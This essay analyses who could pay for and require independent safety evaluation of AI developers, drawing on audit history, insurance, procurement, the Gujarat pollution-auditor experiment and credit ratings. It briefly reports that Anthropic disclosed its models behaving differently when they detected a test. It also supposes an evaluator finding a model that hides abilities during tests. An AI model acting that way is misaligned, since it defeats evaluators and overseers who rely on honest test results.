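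The New York Stock Exchange controlled which companies could list, but it made audits a formal condition rather late. According to *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978), it encouraged better accounts informally during the 1920s, and from April 1932 it asked all companies applying for a listing, except certain railroads, to promise yearly audits. A letter from the exchange (1933) records a rule that every listing application after July 1933 must include an accountant's certificate, which most companies already had by then.

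A company that disliked the exchange's rules could go elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues note that 82 percent of the securities on the rival New York Curb Exchange in late 1933 traded there without the issuing company having supplied any information. The main exchange was also short of staff, with eight members and a few investigators on its listing committee when new listings rose from 300 in 1926 to 759 in the first nine months of 1929. The exchange let the Swedish match company Kreuger and Toll list a bond whose collateral the company could swap, without investigating. Kreuger and Toll then replaced French bonds worth at least $24.5 million with Yugoslav ones worth about $10 million.

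The audits were not thorough. As late as 1939, auditors did not have to inspect a company's inventory or write to its customers to confirm what they owed. Wiesen records that the head of New York's accountants answered "Our conscience" when a senator asked him in 1933 who audited the auditors.

Many audited companies also kept important facts from their shareholders. Only about 62 percent of the companies Zhao and colleagues studied disclosed their sales in 1933. After the 1934 law, share price volatility fell about 10 percent more at the companies that had disclosed least than at those that had disclosed most. Bourveau and colleagues found no clear effect of the audit requirement on share prices or on how easily shares traded. These results are compatible because the law required much more than an audit. Investors had got most companies to hire an auditor, but had less success getting them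 to disclose what was in the accounts.

Those investors were also protecting themselves, since false accounts could cost them their savings. A test of whether an AI model helps people build weapons mostly protects strangers, so investors have less reason to insist on it.

### The conditions AI investors set

Investors sometimes attach conditions to the money they put into AI developers. In 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, reserved the right to halve a planned $40 billion investment in OpenAI if the company didn't restructure its for-profit arm by the end of the year. That same year, Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying an installment for each gigawatt of computing capacity OpenAI put into use.

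One condition involved outside evaluation. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, a strategic investor, required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence. Microsoft had a commercial interest in verification because such a claim would have affected its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's technology. The agreement shows that an investor can write an outside assessment of an AI system into a contract when its own money depends on the result.

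These conditions concern corporate form, computing power and revenue. Funding contracts are mostly confidential, so some investors may have asked for safety tests without the public knowing. Investors' public promises have been much weaker. In 2023, more than 30 venture capital firms signed voluntary commitments to encourage the companies they back to develop AI responsibly, including by auditing and testing their products, but the commitments don't cut off funding to a start-up that skips the tests.

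Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote. In 2024, some Alphabet shareholders proposed an independent assessment of how the company's AI-driven advertising affects human rights. The proposal failed. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have enough votes to defeat any shareholder proposal.

Lenders could go further than shareholders by making an embedded evaluator a condition of a loan and demanding early repayment if the developer expelled the evaluator. But much of the borrowing for AI pays for data centers, and those lenders look mainly at the buildings, the chips and the tenant's ability to pay rent. They would care about an unsafe model if it threatened the rent. Evidence from older industries is also discouraging, because workplace safety got worse at firms whose lenders gained more control.

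### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The listing exposed the company to lawsuits over its prospectus, made it publish a long list of risks, and gave it a share price that can fall when it delays a model.

Private investors could already sue Anthropic for fraud, but they generally had to show that it misled them knowingly or recklessly. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a listing can sue over an important false statement in the registration document without proving intent. If such a statement about safety testing were exposed and the shares sold in Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing lost 10 percent of their value as a result, the buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. California's SB 53, by comparison, allows a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking a published safety promise.

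A company with that much at stake has a strong reason to check a specific claim before publishing it. So do the banks that sell the shares, because they can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks could ask for an outside evaluation as part of that investigation. However, an evaluator that agrees to be named in the document as an expert becomes liable for its own part, so a small nonprofit might sensibly refuse to be named.

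The law also punishes false statements more than weak testing. A developer can reduce its legal risk by testing more carefully or, more cheaply, by claiming less. Courts usually treat a phrase like "committed to safety" as too vague to sue over.

Gadinis highlights three of the risks Anthropic disclosed: its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, its monitoring doesn't cover all of its deployments, and it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These warnings inform outsiders, but no outsider had to test how large the gaps in monitoring are. Warnings also protect the company, because investors who were told about a danger have a weaker case if it materializes. Lawyers therefore tend to list everything. According to a Fortune headline, the section on risks to investors runs to 69,800 words, but the filing contains little about risks to everyone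 else.

Before Anthropic's listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the company is a public benefit corporation. The sale still set a record. Investors don't seem to mind warnings about AI much either. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) noted that both companies published warnings about the speed of AI development and filed to go public in the same fortnight. OpenAI has since delayed its listing.

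### Independent monitoring or market pressure?

Gadinis thinks Anthropic writes good rules and explains its decisions well, but remains "exposed on monitoring". He bases this on many corporate scandals, from the insurer Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew about the trouble well before anyone else. Anthropic's trust can shield directors from shareholders, but directors can't act on a failure that managers have hidden from them, so someone independent has to find and report it.

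Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, worries about investor pressure after the directors know. He told NPR that if the company makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press it to change course. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported a similar concern from Harvard before the listing.

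Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model hides some of its abilities during tests. An independent monitor solves Gadinis's problem, because the board learns of the finding. If the board then delays the model and the shares fall, the monitor can do little about pressure from founders, employees and shareholders to release it. But a written finding makes it riskier for a listed company to tell investors the opposite, because it could be sued. Unfortunately, that risk also gives the company a reason to keep the evaluator away from questions it doesn't want answered in writing.

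On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". He added that the money raised put the company in a stronger position to do the right thing.

His point about the money is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay its bills for a long time without selling more shares. Eleven days later he announced the six-week training delay, which is at least consistent with his promise. But pressure can also come from inside the company. Employees other than the founders could sell at most 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, so nearly all of their new wealth still depended on the share price. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so much wealth would raise "the temperature and egos and sense of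 stakes".

### How an insurer could require a test

Insurers have required inspections before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. American fire insurers later supported the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

An insurer could treat AI in the same way. Suppose a company wants $10 million of cover for an AI customer service agent. Without a test, the insurer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it will have to pay the full amount, an expected cost of $200,000. A good result in a $40,000 test would lower the insurer's estimate to 1 percent and the expected cost to $100,000. The insurer could then cut the premium by $100,000, and the company would save $60,000 after paying for the test. The insurer could also refuse to cover an untested agent.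 techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance* describes insurers setting premiums according to the type of system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it.

Insurers have a particular reason to want outside test results, because the companies most eager to insure their AI may be those that expect it to go wrong. This is adverse selection, the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market, except that here the buyer knows more than the seller. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, found high demand for AI cover, and warned insurers about adverse selection.

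Insurers have much more leverage over a small business than over a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, although one of its sources thought the true amount was much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. If an insurer required a test that OpenAI didn't want, the company could go without the cover.

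### Exclusions and tested policies in 2026

Many business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

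An exclusion doesn't make anyone test anything, since the insurer refuses the risk without examining it. But it does leave businesses looking for separate AI cover, and some of the insurers that sell it want to see how the system performs:

- Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, after its own specialists have examined them.
- Armilla, a start-up, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay out if the model later performs much worse.
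- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against a standard it developed, which includes attempts to make the agents misbehave.

These are real outside tests with financial consequences. They mostly check whether a product works as promised for the business that uses it, such as whether a sales agent invents a discount. The buyer is usually not a frontier developer.

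Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, argue that insurance based on evaluation results can create a financial incentive for AI safety. They write for Armilla, which sells such insurance, but they also cite researchers who think private insurance could act as a form of governance. The nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, is more cautious. Its *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says insurance is "not a ready-made lever" for getting companies to use outside assurance, because insurers themselves need better assurance before they can price the risk.

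### Why a catastrophe is hard to insure

An insurer normally relies on its customers having accidents at different times. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1 percent chance of a $1 million loss in a year, and the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, or $100 million, and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 use the same AI model, and one hidden flaw would hit all of them at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need to have $10 billion available to support a business that brings in little more than $100 million a year.

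Testing can lower the chance of a year of catastrophic losses without reducing the size of those losses. That chance is also hard to estimate. Boiler insurers could count explosions, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organizations to verify developers' safety frameworks, and they expect insurance to follow. Freedman runs an organization that promotes such verification, but their explanation of what insurers lack is still persuasive. Better information wouldn't, however, solve the problem of all policyholders claiming at once.

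A developer also has no financial reason to buy liability cover for damage beyond what it could pay. Nuclear power had the same problem. Since 2024, private insurers have provided $500 million of liability cover for each large American reactor site. Above that, federal law makes all reactor owners share the cost of an accident and caps their total liability. Insurers could therefore cover part of the worst accidents only after Congress had decided who would bear most of the loss.

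### Business customers rarely ask

Business customers provide most of the revenue for a developer like Anthropic and can refuse to buy an untested model, but they seldom do. Partnership on AI reported that demand for independent assurance falls short of its value, and that regulation, liability or market expectations create this demand. The organization's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* (2026) lists the obstacles as unclear regulatory expectations, little awareness of what assurance offers, worries about exposing trade secrets and poor knowledge of the risks of newer systems.

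At a workshop on the report, 46 percent of 76 respondents chose legislation as one of the most promising ways to raise demand for assurance, and 41 percent chose more transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose promoting insurance. People who attend a workshop on assurance aren't typical buyers, but even they had little confidence that the market would create demand on its own.

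Many buyers wouldn't know how to use a test result. Another workshop, on buying AI, found that buyers rarely request even model cards, which are much like system cards, because most procurement staff can't interpret them, according to an account on Wired-Gov. These buyers lacked either the knowledge or the bargaining power to demand more. A SOC 2 report is easier to ask for because even a manager who never reads one can tell when it is missing.

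Each customer also has a reason to wait for others to arrange testing. Suppose a thorough test of a model costs $2 million and is worth $20,000 to each of the 1,000 companies that use it. The test is worth $20 million in total, but no single customer would pay for it. The developer, in turn, has little reason to give testers months of access to satisfy a customer that spends $50,000 a year. The New York exchange and the card networks avoided this problem by setting one rule for everybody.

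Armilla's *Covering AI* reports that some large customers' contracts increasingly require suppliers to carry AI insurance, often for more than 10 million per claim. Armilla profits from that trend. An insurance requirement does not itself require outside testing, but it could lead to testing if the only insurers a supplier can find want to examine the product first.

### What governments ask for as customers

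Governments buy on a scale that few companies can match, so their purchasing rules could matter more. Partnership on AI's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* recommends writing assurance requirements into government procurement. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* describes a weaker British government plan to build AI Management Essentials, a free tool, into its procurement policy. The plan is weaker because companies would use the tool to assess themselves, with no outside evaluation required.

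A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires U.S. federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. This is outside evaluation, but it covers only a specific use, such as deciding who gets a benefit, and an agency without access to the model's internals can test it just by sending queries. Under a second memorandum, from December 2025, agencies must obtain documents such as model cards from sellers of language models. Neither memorandum requires developers to submit their models to an independent evaluator before the government buys them.

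A powerful customer may also press a developer to loosen its restrictions. Gadinis recounts Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over the company's policy against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A developer that depended heavily on military contracts would have found that policy harder to keep.

Even so, defense buyers have clear reasons to want outside tests. A report from Imperial College London on British defense and security found that demand for assurance comes from the danger of errors with severe consequences and the need to check suppliers' claims. Officials turn to third parties partly because they want independent results and partly because they lack the staff to do the tests themselves. Slow procurement, limited funding and barriers to sharing information hold them back. An army would suffer the harm from a faulty targeting system, so it has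 a much stronger reason to pay for a test than a company that buys a chatbot to answer emails.

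## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Customers and investors rarely pay for outside tests of AI models, so the developer often does. When it pays, it usually chooses the evaluator too, and it will probably accept testing more readily because it can avoid evaluators it expects to be harsh. But people who suspect it of doing so will trust a good result less.

In the earlier example, safe developers were worth $10 billion and unsafe ones $4 billion, and investors who thought that 60 percent were safe valued an untested developer at $7.6 billion. If a strict evaluator passes only the safe ones, a pass adds $2.4 billion to a developer's value. Suppose a lenient evaluator also passes half of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 developers, 80 now pass and 60 of those are safe, so a developer that passes is worth $8.5 billion, a gain of only $0.9 billion. A safe developer therefore gains more from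 a strict evaluator, as long as investors can tell which evaluators are strict. If they can't, a safe developer has no reason to choose a strict evaluator, and unsafe developers will look for the most lenient one.

### Contracts, access and jobs

Even without a bribe, an evaluator can have a financial reason to go easy on a client. Suppose a testing firm earns a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer that has a 90 percent chance of renewing the contract each year. The firm can expect nine more years of work on average. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50 percent, the firm can expect only five more years, so the report costs it an average of $2 million in future profit.

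*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes other ties that can make an evaluator's report less critical. Evaluators who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it that they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work there later. The paper also cites Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

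The prospect of a future job at a developer is a particular problem in AI, because evaluators need the same skills that developers pay so much for. METR's head, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier developers. A METR employee who may apply to Anthropic in two years has a mild reason to stay on good terms with it, even if METR never takes Anthropic's money.

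Fear of losing access can influence an evaluator much as fear of losing a contract can. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. METR let each company withdraw silently any time before the company approved the use of its private information. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, explaining that it relies on good working relationships with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

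Any careful reviewer might drop a weak claim about a minor point, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. A company's ability to leave silently is more worrying, because if a fifth company had joined, seen an alarming draft and left, readers would never have known.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The auditors are supposed to measure air and water pollution on three visits a year. They can lose their license for a false report, and a firm may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

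These safeguards didn't work well. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

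- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

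The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of those plants, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

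"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 percent of plants as over the limit for soot and dust, but 59 percent were over it in the repeat checks. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than under the old one. Better auditors joining the experiment therefore can't explain the result. The same auditors seem to have reported more honestly once they no longer risked losing business by doing so.

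Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This pattern fits how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in less than 10 percent of cases when pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when pollution was over ten times the limit.

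The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had a history of breaking the rules.

The experiment can't show how much the central payment achieved by itself, because all the treated plants got the whole package. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution at these plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues expect the parts to work best together. If a fund pays the auditors but plants still choose them, the plants will choose lenient ones. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers.

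The new system had no clear effect on whether plants submitted an audit. In the first year, 70 percent of plants under the new system submitted one, compared with 74 percent under the old system. In the second year, the figures were 70 and 64 percent. This is only weak evidence about AI developers, who can often legally refuse evaluation. The Gujarat plants also got their new auditors for free, because the auditors were paid with money the researchers had raised.

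AI evaluations would be harder to check this way. If one team finds that a model completes 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a second team can rerun the tasks on the same version with the same settings. But it can't so easily repeat METR's judgment that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. To check a judgment like that, it would have to study the same evidence and reach its own view.

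### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, the American agency Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

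Before S&P switched, Moody's gave the higher ratings. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy can't explain the rise, because it should also have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably earned it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, a pattern that greater leniency toward all issuers wouldn't produce.

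A bias of a fifth of a category is modest, and the ratings were still useful. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that charging issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

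That is evidence that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, but not that the best ones deserved their ratings. If top-rated securities default 10 percent of the time and weaker ones 40 percent, the order is right, but a buyer who expected the top ones to default less than 1 percent of the time has been badly misled. An AI evaluator could likewise rank five models correctly by safety but rate all of them safer than they are.

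Charging investors doesn't remove bias either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters favor the positions their paying clients have taken in a company. This bias was weaker when the company's investors were more sophisticated and so more likely to notice it.

An AI evaluator may feel a similar pull toward its donors' views. Someone who gives money because AI might cause a catastrophe may find an alarming report more satisfying than one that finds little risk. METR has agreed several times that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which is some evidence that it can resist this pressure.

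### Five ways to pay for AI evaluation

Developers, donors, governments, a shared industry fund or insurers could pay for AI evaluation. The table compares the likely effects of each option, assuming that a developer can still refuse evaluation unless a law requires it.

| Who pays | Independence from the developer | Capacity | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak if it also chooses the evaluator | Large, and quick to build | Easiest to get |
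| Donors | Better, but the evaluator still needs access | Limited by gifts and by competition for staff | Fairly easy if the developer can redact |
| Government | Strong, though politics may interfere | Depends on budgets and salaries | Mixed, since a finding may lead to restrictions |
| Industry fund | Fairly strong if the fund chooses the evaluator | Could grow with the industry's spending | Harder, since the developer gives up its choice |
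| Insurers | Strong for losses the insurer would have to pay | Could hire the same specialists | Unlikely for large risks without a law |

#### Developers

When Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models, it wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to Stanciuc, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because no pooled or government funding exists yet.

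This is a reasonable defense. A developer can sign a contract in weeks, while a new law or fund may take years. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend their expected $1 billion evenly over five years, together they will invest $400 million a year. METR, by comparison, raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. The people Accenture trains and the tools they build would still be useful if someone else paid for them later.

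Accenture is also so large that losing Anthropic's money would hardly hurt it. Even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3 percent of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, could depend on the contract much more. Accenture also uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, more widely than any other customer, so the two companies have other business to protect.

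A temporary arrangement can also last a long time. The big credit-rating agencies still charge issuers more than fifty years after S&P began doing so. An evaluator with a lucrative contract would have reason to lobby against a system that assigned evaluators at random.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, University of Houston law professor Weil (2026) criticizes proposals such as the FRONTIER Act because developers would typically choose and pay the licensed private organizations that check them. Weil expects these organizations to compete by being lenient. The proposals use private organizations because the government lacks technical expertise, but the government would need much of that expertise to identify the lenient ones and revoke their licenses.

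Supporters of private checks often point to Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers pay to test their products. Weil answers that a faulty toaster usually harms the people who bought it, so buyers want the test to be real. An AI model may instead harm people who had no part in buying it, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

The Gujarat experiment partly answers Weil's point about expertise. The regulator there didn't need to understand every audit, because colleges could repeat a fifth of the measurements and catch auditors who had made up their results. A government could check many AI tests the same way. Weil's objection is much stronger for judgments that nobody can check with a second measurement.

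#### Donors

METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. It also has money from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it does accept significant free use of the companies' models.

That free use is worth money, and a developer could end it. Donors or governments could remove this dependence by paying the normal price, although METR would still need permission to test models that aren't on sale.

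Donors also have trouble paying for enough staff, because a charity can't offer employees shares comparable to Anthropic's. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that most of the funding comes from a small group of donors.

Refusing a developer's money doesn't give an evaluator control over what it publishes, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's unpaid November study showed.

#### Governments

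A government can pay evaluators from taxes, so they don't need a developer's contract or a donor's approval. It can also give them classified information about weapons that would help them judge how dangerous a model's answer is. However, it may want its own country's developers to stay ahead, or it may be in an unrelated dispute with one of them, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic.

Developers might trust government testers with secrets they would keep from a private firm. But they know that a bad result could lead to an order to restrict a model, like the one the US government gave Anthropic in the summer of 2026. A government evaluator that can't require access may therefore see less than a private one with no power.

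#### A shared industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which developers might pay 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they estimated that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. Google would owe about $90 million and Meta about $60 million if all of their planned capital spending for 2026 counted as spending on general-purpose AI.

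An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. The fund would move evaluators to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, could provide the initial money.

Like the Gujarat system, the proposal takes both the payment and the choice of evaluator away from the company under review. But it doesn't include Gujarat's random repeat checks or accuracy bonus, which may have been just as important. The fund could add the checks fairly easily by paying a second team to rerun some of the tests.

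A voluntary fund would also depend on its biggest contributors. If Google provided a third of the money and threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund's managers would face the same pressure as an evaluator with one large client. A law requiring contributions would mostly solve this.

Developers would probably object most to opening their systems to people they hadn't chosen. Before choosing an evaluator at random, the fund could let the developer reject candidates for stated security reasons. The developer would still have some protection against a careless evaluator, but it couldn't easily pick a friendly one.

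#### Insurers

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay the claims, so it would want an accurate evaluation. It could hire the evaluators and keep checking on the developer throughout the policy. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay, which it can do without judging any model.

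Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories for the same reason. Weil also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and monitoring, would make a catastrophe less likely.

But Weil accepts that insurers would have little reason to price the most extreme risks correctly, because an insurer, like a developer, can't lose more than it owns. For those risks, an insurer has no more at stake than an auditor the developer pays. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

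#### Using developers' money without letting them choose

Developers' money is available now, while most of the better systems need a law or a new institution. A developer could still give up some control immediately by paying a fixed fee in advance to an outside body, which would choose the evaluator and pay a second team to repeat a random fifth of the tests. The evaluator would then have less to lose from a harsh report, and the repeated tests would make a false report riskier. It would still need the developer to grant it access again the following year.
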